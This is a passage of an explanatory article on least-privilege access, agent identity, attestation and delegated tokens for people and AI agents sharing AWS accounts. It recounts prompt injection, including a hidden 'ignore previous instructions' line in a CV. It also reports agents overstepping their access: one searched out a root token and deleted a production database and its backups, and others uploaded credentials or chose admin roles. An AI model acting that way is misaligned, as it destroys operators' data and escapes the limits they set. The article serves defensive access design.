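# Least-Privilege Access for Teams of People and AI Agents on Shared Cloud Infrastructure

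## How access works when people and agents share a cloud account

Least privilege is the rule that a person or program should have only the permissions its job requires. Computer scientists wrote it down about fifty years ago, and organisations have since applied it, with uneven results, to employees, servers and scripts. Many now have to apply it to AI agents too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools and credentials. Agents often work in the same cloud account as the staff. In a cloud account, a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps one customer's databases, files and servers, together with the rules on who may use them.

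An invented software company, used here as an example, has eight engineers and two analysts. The engineers write the product, review each other's changes and take turns on call. The analysts study how customers use the product and what it costs to run. Four AI agents work with them. A coding agent picks up tickets, edits code and runs tests. A deployment agent releases finished changes. A cost-reporting agent writes a weekly summary of cloud spending. An incident-response agent investigates alarms and attempts repairs. The company has a test account for trying things out, a production account that serves customers, and a log account that stores records of activity in the other two.

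### One request from start to finish

When the cost-reporting agent needs last month's usage file from a storage bucket (a named container for files), the model cannot open the bucket itself, so it produces a structured call that names a tool and its arguments. The ordinary software around the model turns that call into a request to AWS and attaches a credential.

AWS first authenticates the request by matching its credential to a principal, which is any person, service or agent that the system can identify and grant access to. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the principal "the unit of accountability in a computer system". If the agent uses an engineer's login, both act as the same principal, and AWS cannot tell their actions apart. The agent can instead assume a role, an identity that has permissions but no password of its own.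 AWS then issues temporary credentials for the role, including a token, which is a string of data that a program presents to prove its right to act. Many tokens used elsewhere are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them.

Authorization follows: AWS decides whether this principal may do this thing. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, the service gathers the facts of the request into a request context, which here would hold the action (read a file), the resource (that bucket), the principal, the time and network address, and any labels on the bucket. It compares them with the policies that apply. A policy is a document that allows or denies named actions on named resources, sometimes under conditions such as a date. Within one account the basic logic fits on a line:

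access = (at least one policy allows it) AND (every permission ceiling that applies allows it) AND (no policy denies it)

A permission ceiling limits what grants can allow a principal to do. AWS refuses a request that no policy covers, and one explicit denial overrides any grants. A principal's effective permissions are what it can do after AWS combines the grants, denials and ceilings. If a bucket and an agent's role belong to different accounts, a policy in each account has to allow the request. The main exception is the root user, the login that comes with the account itself, because AWS generally allows any request it makes inside its own account.

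An enforcement point outside the model carries out the decision by checking each request and allowing or refusing it. AWS runs one for its own services, and the company can add another closer to the agent, at the tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for deciding on each action at the tool call, because identity, intent, permission and policy all have to fit together at that moment. A check there can take account of the task and what the user asked for, while AWS's check is based on the role and the bucket. The AWS check is harder to avoid, though, because an agent that can run its own scripts may reach the storage service without going through the tool.

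If the company has switched on logging for that kind of access, the last step is a log entry recording which principal did what, to which resource, when, and with what result. The entry doesn't record why the principal acted. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other security agencies, describes a scenario in which an attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity, and the audit logs look legitimate.

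### Least privilege and complete checking

AWS's rules apply some principles much older than cloud computing. Saltzer and Schroeder's paper sets out eight such principles in its opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine after something goes wrong.

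The paper's example is an airline. A reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for any passenger the clerk can name. A boarding clerk can also print the passenger lists for certain flights. The airline may want to withhold that permission from the reservation clerk so that a police request for a list goes to the right level of management.

Complete mediation is the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It requires a foolproof way of identifying where each request came from. It also makes it risky to reuse the result of an earlier check, since the authority behind that result may have changed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a modern example in which a customer-support agent receives broad access at start-up and the system keeps relying on that first approval. An attacker who compromises the agent's scheduling component can then use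 sensitive account functions that ought to require a fresh check each time.

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to deny access by default, because people are then more likely to notice mistakes. A faulty rule for granting access tends to lock out somebody who then complains, whereas a faulty rule for blocking access lets somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

These principles leave two gaps. Least privilege depends on someone knowing what the job requires. Complete checking ensures that a check happens, but it is of little use if the wrong party is checked.

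### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains the problem of the wrong party with what Hardy calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Tymshare had given the compiler a licence to write to files in the directory SYSX, because the compiler was stored there and kept its statistics file, STAT, there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named BILL.

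One customer learned that name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system checked this access and applied its rules correctly, since the compiler was allowed to write to BILL even though the customer was not. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence from Tymshare, with no way to specify which it was using for a particular write. Least privilege would have helped only partly. If the compiler had been allowed to write only to STAT, it could not have destroyed BILL, but a customer could still have named STAT and ruined that file.

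Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that identify a file and authorise its use. The customer would hand over a ticket for the output file, and a customer with no right to BILL would have no ticket for it.

An agent that serves many people under its own broad permissions is in much the same position as the compiler. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow that, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. Under delegation, the agent acts with a credential that names both itself and the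 person it is acting for, which at least gives the enforcement point the information it needs to refuse the request.

### What changes when the principal is an AI agent

An engineer can read a fixed script and list the permissions it needs. An employee improvises more, but at a human pace and within a job that colleagues understand. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) notes that with an agent "there is no fixed program to analyze". Its example is an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, saying that the work is done. In GitLab, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions. Nobody could have listed either set before knowing the task. Granting everything the agent might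 ever need is easier, but it abandons least privilege.

Attackers can also redirect an agent by planting instructions in text it reads, which is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. SQL injection, the older attack in the title, slips database commands into ordinary input such as a web form. Programmers can prevent it with queries that keep data and commands separate. A language model doesn't separate them, because it predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text it is given. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that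 a complete fix will ever exist.

Forbidding agents to take instructions from what they read would not work either. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent learns to use a tool from the tool's documentation, which is outside text meant to change the agent's behaviour.

Defences have improved a good deal since then. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode, where an automated check reviews the agent's actions. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's Codex with its own automatic review. However, the testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so the Claude result is weaker evidence about attackers who adapt to the current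 models. Anthropic also writes that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

It is safer to design access on the assumption that some injections will get through. David C recommends safeguards outside the model and passes on a rule of thumb that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule would severely restrict the example company's incident-response agent, which has to read logs that may contain whatever strangers typed into the product.

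Agents also work fast and can run in many copies, some of which start other agents to handle parts of a task. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US standards institute NIST, warns that an agent may try several routes to its goal and along the way pick up orphaned credentials, which are left over after their original use.

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes an incident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to the article, the coding agent Cursor was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a private area for testing, when a credential failed to match. It searched unrelated files and found a token with root-level access. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a single call to the hosting company Railway then deleted the production database and its volume-level backups.

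Railway describes the same mechanism. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes on the company's blog that the token was long-lived and stored on disk, and that the API carried out deletions immediately, although the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same delay to the API. The token was a standing privilege, a permission that stays usable even when no one needs it. What the agent could do therefore depended on the credentials on the disk, regardless of the job PocketOS had given it.

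### Four ways access causes harm

The most familiar failure is honest error, in which the principal means well but has the facts wrong, as when an engineer runs a command in the wrong window. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post about its coding agent, mentions an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test resource. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, possibly someone else's, and tried to delete it. Authentication doesn't prevent these errors, because the principal is who it claims to be. The request fails only if the principal lacks permission to act on the mistaken target.

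In a prompt injection attack, the right principal is again acting, but toward an attacker's goal. David C advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If an agent can read customer records and send email, an attacker could use it to email the records out, even if each permission looked reasonable when it was granted.

A thief with a stolen key can get into the account even if the model makes no mistake, because the system accepts any valid key. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns about keys that never change and keys that several agents share. Monitoring may be slow to catch the theft, because detection tools look for unusual behaviour and the thief is using a trusted identity. Credentials that expire quickly give a thief less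 time to use them, but they do much less to prevent honest mistakes, since an agent can make the same mistake with a fresh credential.

Finally, an agent may do something nobody asked for, though in most documented cases it is still trying to help. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. Its internal incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster and another that attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. Later, an agent asked to set up read-only billing access chose a role with full administrative control, and Anthropic's automated check blocked it. An agent with a goal of its own would be more serious. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception.

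It is hard to establish how often agents do serious unrequested harm. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It found a harmful, production-level action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. Rates in ordinary use are presumably much lower, since the sample included only flagged sessions. The figures also combine cases of overeager, mistaken and hijacked agents.

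## One named identity for each person and each agent

When a production database disappears, an investigator has to work out whether an engineer made a mistake, an attacker redirected an agent, or someone used a stolen key. The investigator starts with the name in the log, which is useful only if it belongs to a single person or agent.

### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

Suppose all eight engineers at the example company sign in to production as "admin". The log records that admin deleted a database at 14:05, but any of the eight could have done it. When one engineer leaves, the company has to change the password and give the new one to the other seven. Until it changes the password, the former employee can still sign in.

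When an agent uses one engineer's login, the log looks more precise but may be wrong. It might name Maya for a change the agent made while she was at lunch. This is impersonation, in which the agent acts under someone else's credential and systems identify only that person. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a design guide from an industry group, describes an operations agent that reuses an engineer's credentials to change production settings and release unapproved code. NIST adds that sharing credentials undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action even if that person denies it. Maya could blame the agent for her own mistake or be blamed for one the agent made. The company also can't revoke the agent's access without locking Maya out.

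Several agents may instead share a service account, which is an account made for software. If the company's four agents need the sets of permissions P1, P2, P3 and P4, the shared account must hold all of them together:

permissions of each agent = P1 ∪ P2 ∪ P3 ∪ P4

When the agents share one account, the cost-reporting agent, which only needs to read bills and usage files, can also release code. If the incident-response agent starts doing damage, disabling the account also stops releases and cost reports, so staff may hesitate when they should act quickly. With separate identities, they can stop one agent alone. Kalyanasundaram (2026), in *Designing IAM for AI Agents*, adds that a company can then suspend or revoke an agent without affecting the people who use it.

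People share credentials mostly because it is convenient. An agent on a developer's laptop usually runs under the developer's own account, and NIST notes that many developers prefer to work locally. NIST suggests confining such agents to a sandbox, a restricted area where they can run code without reaching the rest of the machine. A sandbox helps with attribution only if the agent also gets its own credentials there. A commenter on NIST's post from the software project Atsign wrote that guidance alone won't change these habits, because each was the fastest way to get an agent working.

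The Coalition for Secure AI tells organisations to eliminate shared accounts in their first phase of adoption, but it makes one exception for a "crew" of collaborating agents, which may share a service account if special hardware protects the keys. Sharing may be tolerable for agents that do the same work with the same permissions. The example company's four agents have little in common, so each needs its own account.

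### A person's identity from hiring to departure

The company gives each employee one account in a central directory. With single sign-on, that account opens every other system. Maya, for example, doesn't need a separate AWS password that she could reuse or lose. When she wants to use AWS, her browser goes to the company's identity provider, the service that checks who she is. The provider signs a statement naming her, and AWS verifies the signature before opening a session under a role that her job allows.

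The login should resist phishing. An attacker with a fake login page can collect a password and a one-time code and pass both to the real site within seconds. A passkey or hardware security key prevents this because it holds a private key made for one web address. The browser includes the address in the data that the key signs, so a signature made on a lookalike site is useless on the real one. The protection ends once Maya has logged in, because an attacker who uses malware to copy her session cookie (the data that keeps her browser logged in) can skip the login.

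On the day Maya leaves, the human resources system records her departure and the directory disables her account. Connected systems can receive the change through a standard called SCIM. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes SCIM as automating the creation, updating and removal of identities across systems.

When a team member leaves, disabling her account blocks new logins but may not end the access she already has. Temporary AWS credentials keep working until they expire unless somebody revokes the session. A permanent key she made for a script also keeps working, because the script doesn't use single sign-on. The departure checklist therefore has to include the keys she created and the agents she was responsible for.

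### Registering an agent and retiring it

Agents don't go through human resources, so the company needs another place to record them. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends extending the existing directory into an agent registry instead of building a separate system. The registry holds each agent's identifier and version, the identities its running software may use, its owner and contact details, its risk class, and whether it is active or revoked.

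A purpose and an expiry date are useful additions to each entry. The entry for the cost-reporting agent might give its purpose as "summarise last week's cloud spending for the finance meeting". A reviewer can then see that something is wrong if the agent can also delete files. When the entry expires, perhaps after six months, somebody has to decide whether the company still needs the agent.

Each agent's owner should be a named person, with a deputy for absences. The owner approves changes to the agent's permissions, answers alerts about it and decides when to retire it. Other people may give the agent tasks, as when an analyst asks for a cost report from an agent that an engineer owns. Ownership ensures that somebody has the job of stopping the agent if it does something wrong, though it doesn't settle who is to blame.

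In the coalition's workflow, registration is part of releasing the software. A build system assembles the agent and signs it, then the deployment system requests an identity that refers to that signed version. Any credentials come through a secrets manager and are never packaged with the software, where anyone with a copy could read them.

The coalition bases the strength of the controls on both an agent's capabilities and the harm it could do. A bot that answers public questions can use a narrow service account with basic logging. Agents with administrative or deployment duties need short-lived identities, continuous checks and human involvement. The company's deployment and incident-response agents would fall into this group. Even the simplest agent has to be in the registry.

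When the company retires an agent, it revokes the agent's identity and tokens, erases its private keys, deals with any sensitive data the agent stored, and withdraws any rights the agent passed to other agents. The registry entry should stay, marked as retired, and no later agent should reuse the name. Otherwise, an investigator could attribute old log entries to the wrong agent.

### One agent, many running copies

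The company registers one incident-response agent, but when many alarms go off, a dozen copies may be running, each investigating a different one. The copies share code, an owner and a purpose, but each has read different logs, and perhaps only one has read an attacker's instructions.

Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends both a persistent identity for the agent and a separate identity for each running copy. A single name can combine the two by placing the copy's identifier after the agent's name, as in "incident-response/7f3c". The first part can be looked up in the registry, and the second identifies the running copy.

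If all copies use the same identity, the company has fewer certificates and names to manage, but it cannot isolate one hijacked copy, and its logs mix the actions of all twelve. Separate identities solve both problems but create names that nobody knows in advance, so administrators must grant permissions to the registered agent, or to a pattern such as "incident-response/*", and rely on the system that issues names to put each copy under the right agent. Separate identities are worth the effort for the incident-response and deployment agents. They matter less for the cost-reporting agent, which normally runs one copy a week, because the time of an action usually shows which copy took it.

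A workload identity is given to running software on proof of what it is and where it runs, in place of a stored password or key. DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* argues that agents need no special kind of identity beyond this if each agent maps to exactly one workload, a registry serves as the source of truth, and the identity continues throughout the agent's life. If one server process hosts three agents, for example, its workload identity cannot distinguish them. DataRobot believes that most real collections of agents fail at least one of these conditions. It sells software for running agents, and its argument is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how common the problem is.

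### How software proves its identity without a stored secret

A company can move its passwords out of configuration files and into a secrets manager, but the agent then needs a password for the secrets manager. If the company encrypts that password, the agent needs the key that decrypts it. Engineers call this the problem of the first secret, or "secret zero". Attestation avoids this problem by having a trusted part of the system check evidence about the software, such as which machine it runs on and which program file it came from.

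SPIFFE, short for Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open framework for giving such identities to software, and SPIRE is a program that implements it. An administrator first writes a rule on the SPIRE server, for example that a process running from the approved incident-response package may receive the name spiffe://company.example/incident-response. The process then gets its certificate in four steps:

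1. A SPIRE helper program starts on the machine. (SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) On AWS it can send the server a document, signed by AWS, that identifies the virtual machine. The server checks the signature and accepts the machine.
2. The incident-response software starts and asks the helper for an identity through a local connection. It presents no password.
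3. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the connection, and gathers facts such as its user account and the package it came from.
4. If the facts match the administrator's rule, the software receives a private key and a certificate containing its SPIFFE name. The certificate typically lasts about an hour, and the helper renews it automatically.

The incident-response software can then use the private key to prove its name to another service without sending the key. The other service checks that the SPIRE server signed the certificate. A rule like this one gives every copy of the software the same name, so the company needs another step to tell the copies apart, such as a separate rule for each run.

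Cloud providers offer a simpler version for software on their own machines. On AWS, for example, the company attaches a role to a virtual machine, and programs there fetch temporary credentials for that role from a local address. A deployment agent on a code-hosting service such as GitHub can instead present a signed token that names its repository and branch. AWS checks the token and exchanges it for temporary credentials, so the company doesn't store an AWS key in the repository.

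The virtual-machine method identifies the machine more than the agent. Two agents on the same machine can normally fetch the same role's credentials. An agent that can run commands can fetch them and, if an attacker has redirected it, send them elsewhere. Keeping agents on separate machines, or in containers with separate roles, prevents them from sharing credentials this way, but a redirected agent can still send its own credentials elsewhere.

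### What attestation leaves to trust

Attestation replaces a stored secret with trust in the components that do the checking. The company has to trust AWS's signature, the information the operating system provides, and the SPIRE server, whose signing key can create any identity in the system. It also has to trust the administrator who wrote the rules, because a mistaken rule that gives the deployment agent's name to every process on a machine will still produce valid certificates.

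These dependencies grow when agents from several organisations work together. A reader from Hushmesh, a security company, commented under NIST's August post that an agent inherits the weaknesses of whoever operates it, including their staff and key management, and that anyone relying on the agent inherits them too. The description is accurate, but the reader also called for a new architecture that would let people check these dependencies, and Hushmesh has an interest in that conclusion because it has been working on one.

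Special hardware can reduce the need to trust the operating system. In the Coalition for Secure AI's design for high-risk agents, the software runs inside a protected area of the processor and creates its key there. The processor signs a report tying the key to a measurement of the code, and an attestation service checks the report before issuing an identity. Someone who takes over the rest of the machine should not be able to swap the code and keep the identity.

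An attacker could replace an agent's approved model without changing the agent's credentials. The coalition therefore proposes a signed manifest that lists the model's identifier, version and provider. At run time, an attestation service compares the loaded model with the manifest and blocks high-impact actions if they don't match. A company can do this for a model on its own machines, but if it uses a model through a provider's online service, it normally has to trust the provider about which model answered.

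None of these checks covers what the agent has read. A prompt injection doesn't change the code, the model or the machine, so a hijacked incident-response agent would pass every check and renew its certificate.

### Agent identity products

AGNTCY, an open project for connecting agents, has its own identity system, which authenticates agents and validates the metadata that describes them. It does the same for multi-agent systems and for Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which connect agents to tools and data in a standard format. The system relies on verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a recipient can check using the issuer's public key. AGNTCY's *Identity* compares an agent's credentials to a driving licence. A company that receives a request from a supplier's agent could use a verifiable credential to check who issued the agent's identity, even if the two companies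 share no directory.

A valid credential doesn't make the agent safe. The example company also has little need for this system yet, because all its agents work inside accounts it controls. DataRobot observes that the task is easier for products built for a single organisation, because one system issues each identity and can monitor every step the agent takes.

IBM sells a product of that kind, described in *Agentic AI identity management*, which brings agent identity, delegation, enforcement and audit records together across several clouds. IBM argues that most organisations manage machine credentials in disconnected tools, which leaves gaps between them. The example company keeps everything in AWS and could start with the directory and roles it already has.

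### How identity reaches the log

People and agents often act through roles, so a log can fail to show who acted even when each has a unique identity. AWS offers two fields for preserving that identity. The session name is a label attached when someone assumes a role, and each new role session gets its own. The source identity can name the person or agent that started the session, and AWS keeps it unchanged when the session moves from one role to another.

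In the following invented example, the company wrongly lets engineers and the incident-response agent use the same repair role. Each column shows the main contents of one log entry for a database deletion.

| Field | If Maya did it | If the agent did it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:09 | 02:14:09 |
| Action | DeleteDBInstance | DeleteDBInstance |
| Database | orders-replica | orders-replica |
| Role | production-repair | production-repair |
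| Session name | maya | ir-7f3c |
| Source identity | maya | incident-response |
| Temporary key ends in | K4TQ | 9WXD |

The investigator can tell from the session name and source identity that the incident-response agent deleted the database, and which copy of the agent did it. Without them, the two entries would differ only in the temporary key, which a reader can't interpret by itself.

A program that takes up a role normally chooses its own session name, so a careless or hijacked agent could call itself "maya". The role's trust policy, which lists who may take it up, can require a particular name or pattern. The company should also have its sign-on system or agent launcher set the source identity before the agent starts. The agent then cannot change it within that chain of sessions. But if the agent finds one of Maya's permanent keys, it can start a new chain, and AWS will record its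 actions as hers.

Tracing a copy that has already shut down takes several records. The investigator looks up the key ending in 9WXD and finds the entry for when AWS issued it, which shows who assumed the role and when. The agent platform's log connects copy 7f3c to an alarm or a request, and the registry lists the owner. If the platform deletes its records when a copy stops, the investigator may be unable to trace "7f3c" a week later. The company should send those records to its log account, where the agents have no permission to change or delete them.

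The Coalition for Secure AI recommends attaching a correlation ID, a shared number, to every event in one piece of work, even when several agents take part. An investigator can then collect the events with that number and sort them by the number of handoffs between agents. The coalition also wants each log entry to include the agent, the user it acted for, the decision and its reason, and the version of the policy that applied. AWS's single source identity field can't hold both the agent's name and Maya's if she asked for the repair. The company can record her name as a session tag, a label that AWS logs when the agent takes on the role, or use a token that names both of them.

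### Access reviews and orphaned agents

Permissions and agents often remain after the work they were for has ended. In a periodic access review, each owner confirms or removes each identity and permission on their list. For an agent, the owner needs to see its purpose, its current permissions, when it last used them, and any change to its software or model since the previous review. A permission unused for months is a good candidate for removal, although the incident-response agent may have one it needs only in rare emergencies.

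Reviewers often approve everything to get through the list. NIST describes a similar problem in which agents ask for permission so often that people learn to click "allow" without reading. Expiry dates make this less dangerous because an agent stops if its owner ignores the renewal request, and somebody who needs it will complain. The company has to warn owners well before the expiry date, or the incident-response agent could expire in the middle of an outage.

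Quarterly reviews also miss copies that live for ten minutes. People can review the registered agents while software compares the registry with the logs every day. The comparison should find three kinds of orphan:

- a registered agent whose owner has left the company
- a running agent that nobody registered
- a credential that still works after its agent has gone

Leftover credentials caused serious harm in the breach of Drift, a chat product from the sales-software company Salesloft. Kolhe (2026) reports in *Identity and Authorization* that tokens stayed active for months after the workflows that used them had ended, and that the breach compromised more than 700 organisations. A review limited to active agents would have missed such tokens, so the review list has to start from the credentials as well as the registry.

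The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that a company should be able to use its logs alone to list the agents active in a given period and the permissions they had at the time. For each action, the company should also be able to identify the agent, the person it acted for, and the policy that allowed it. The example company could test this on the logs from one ordinary week, before an incident requires it.

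### The NIST project on agent identity

In February 2026 the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products, proposed a project on identity for software and AI agents. The concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, covers identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the users they act for, logging their actions, and tracking the data that influences them. It considers existing standards such as SPIFFE and SCIM. The NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide based on systems built in NIST's laboratories.

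The paper consists largely of questions and sets no requirements. The questions cover what information an agent's identity must include, whether to tie that identity to particular hardware, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. One proposed use case, software development and deployment, closely matches the example company. The first stage excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which are harder to control.

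Comments closed on 2 April. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference talk. One was *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) from SpruceID, which builds open-source identity software and offered its experience of designing identity systems that can be adapted for agents. *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026) describes the view of the password-manager company 1Password, which regards agent identity as several separate problems, including enrolment, attestation and authentication. Both companies sell identity products, and their responses don't show what the other respondents wanted.

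The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describes the same project as the February paper but uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".

In its August post, NIST drew on the comments and concluded that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. NIST regards existing standards as the foundation for this. Some readers disagreed in replies below the post. One argued that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. That is a fair objection to relying on identity alone, but the company still needs identities to know which agent to stop.

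In September, NIST (2026) completed separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The second post in the agent series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October. Galluzzo's listing for 10 November still described the NCCoE demonstration project as planned. In August, intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

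## How an agent acts on a person's behalf

Maya asks the incident-response agent to find out why the orders database is slow. The agent has its own name and certificate, but these don't determine whose permissions it should use. Maya may do things in production that the agent never should, and the agent may reach systems that she can't. The agent can use its own permissions, impersonate Maya, or act as her delegate.

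### Own rights, impersonation and delegation

An agent with its own rights has one role and uses it no matter who is asking. This is easy to set up, and the agent's owner can review it by reading a single list of permissions. It works well if everyone who uses the agent could do the same things without it. Otherwise the agent can become a confused deputy. An analyst who is allowed to see only one team's bills could ask the cost-reporting agent for every team's, and AWS would allow the request because the agent's role permits it.

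Under impersonation, the agent presents a credential that identifies only Maya. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard, describes the impersonator as "indistinguishable from" the other party within the rights the credential covers. Existing services need no changes, and Maya can't use the agent to get more than her own permissions. The credential can also be more limited than her login in what it covers, how long it lasts or how often it works.

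People often give an agent their whole login. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written by a group of identity specialists, calls this the most pressing security threat to agent systems. Members of the group report that private equity firms run assistants under partners' logins to study possible acquisitions, and that insurers have agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The response gives no names or counts, so it shows that the practice exists in sensitive work but not how common it is.

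With delegation, the credential names both the person and the agent. For example, a service can check that Maya may restart the database and that the agent may do so for her. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers delegation for anything beyond simple, tool-like operations. Delegation takes more work because each service, or a gateway in front of it, has to read both names and apply rules to each. The OpenID Foundation reports that identity teams sometimes get only days to connect an agent, so they fall back on the API keys they already have.

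### The Amazon outage of December 2025

An outage at AWS shows what can happen when a tool inherits an engineer's permissions. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cited four people familiar with the matter, who said engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding tool change a system that customers use to study their cloud costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also made the changes without a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

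In its published reply, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said that the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. It argued that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

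Amazon employees described a second AI-related outage to the Financial Times, but the company calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". An Amazon spokesperson did confirm the December interruption to Reuters, and the company acknowledged to the Financial Times that AI tools were involved, calling their involvement a "coincidence".

Both accounts therefore describe a tool working under a role that was too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but a separate limit on Kiro's permissions could have blocked the deletion even though the engineer's role was misconfigured.

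### Agents that run with no user present

The cost-reporting agent starts at six on Monday mornings, when nobody is there to delegate access to it. The company could store a long-lived token from one of the analysts and let the agent use it each week. RFC 8693 allows for this by letting a server issue a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens, when the agent has to work after the user's session has ended. The agent then has a standing privilege in the analyst's name. If she leaves the company, either the reports stop or her access stays active. The OpenID Foundation describes production systems that keep tokens with four-month lifetimes in vaults for agents, which makes them permanent keys in practice.

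Giving this agent its own narrow rights is better, because it needs only to read billing data and write one report, and its registry entry already lists an owner who answers for it. Its log entries should then name no user. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), an early proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, takes this approach. It adds one field for the agent and another for whoever started the work, and the second may stay empty if the agent operates independently.

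The incident-response agent needs both its own rights and delegated ones. When an alarm starts it, it can read logs and measurements under its own rights. If the repair needs more access, it can ask the on-call engineer and continue with rights she delegates to it. The OpenID Foundation suggests an existing standard for such requests, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which contacts the person through a channel separate from the agent's session.

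### Exchanging one token for another

Delegated tokens usually come from OAuth, a family of standards that lets software obtain limited access without a person's password. An authorization server issues the tokens, and RFC 8693 describes how a program can trade the tokens it has for a new one. In Maya's case, the exchange has four steps:

1. The agent sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents Maya, and an actor token, which represents the agent. It also names the service it wants to use and the permissions it wants.
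2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for her. Maya's token can include a field called "may_act" that names an agent with permission to do so.
3. If the server agrees, it issues a new token for that service.
4. The agent presents the new token to the service, which checks it before carrying out the request.

The main contents of the new token might look like this, with notes on the right:

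```
"sub":   "maya@company.example"            subject: the person it acts for
"act":   {"sub": "incident-response/7f3c"} actor: the agent doing the work
"aud":   "https://orders.company.example"  audience: the service it is for
"scope": "logs:read replica:restart"       permissions, separated by spaces
"exp":   1796134200                        expiry: 14:10 UTC, 1 December 2026
```

The actor token is optional in the standard. If the agent omits it, the new token identifies only Maya, so the agent impersonates her instead of acting as her delegate. The company can prevent this by setting its server to require an actor token. The server should also authenticate the program making the request. Otherwise, Jones and colleagues warn, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others.

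Asking for several services at once can grant more than the agent intended. RFC 8693 treats the request as covering every listed permission at every listed service:

requested access = scopes × services

An agent that requests "read" and "restart" for the log service and the database in a single token is requesting four permissions, including permission to restart the log service. The agent should request a separate token for each service.

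AWS's own services expect AWS credentials rather than the delegated token, so the company would put a gateway in front of its database controls. The gateway would check the token, make the AWS request under a role with narrow permissions, and record the names of both the person and the agent.

### The intersection rule

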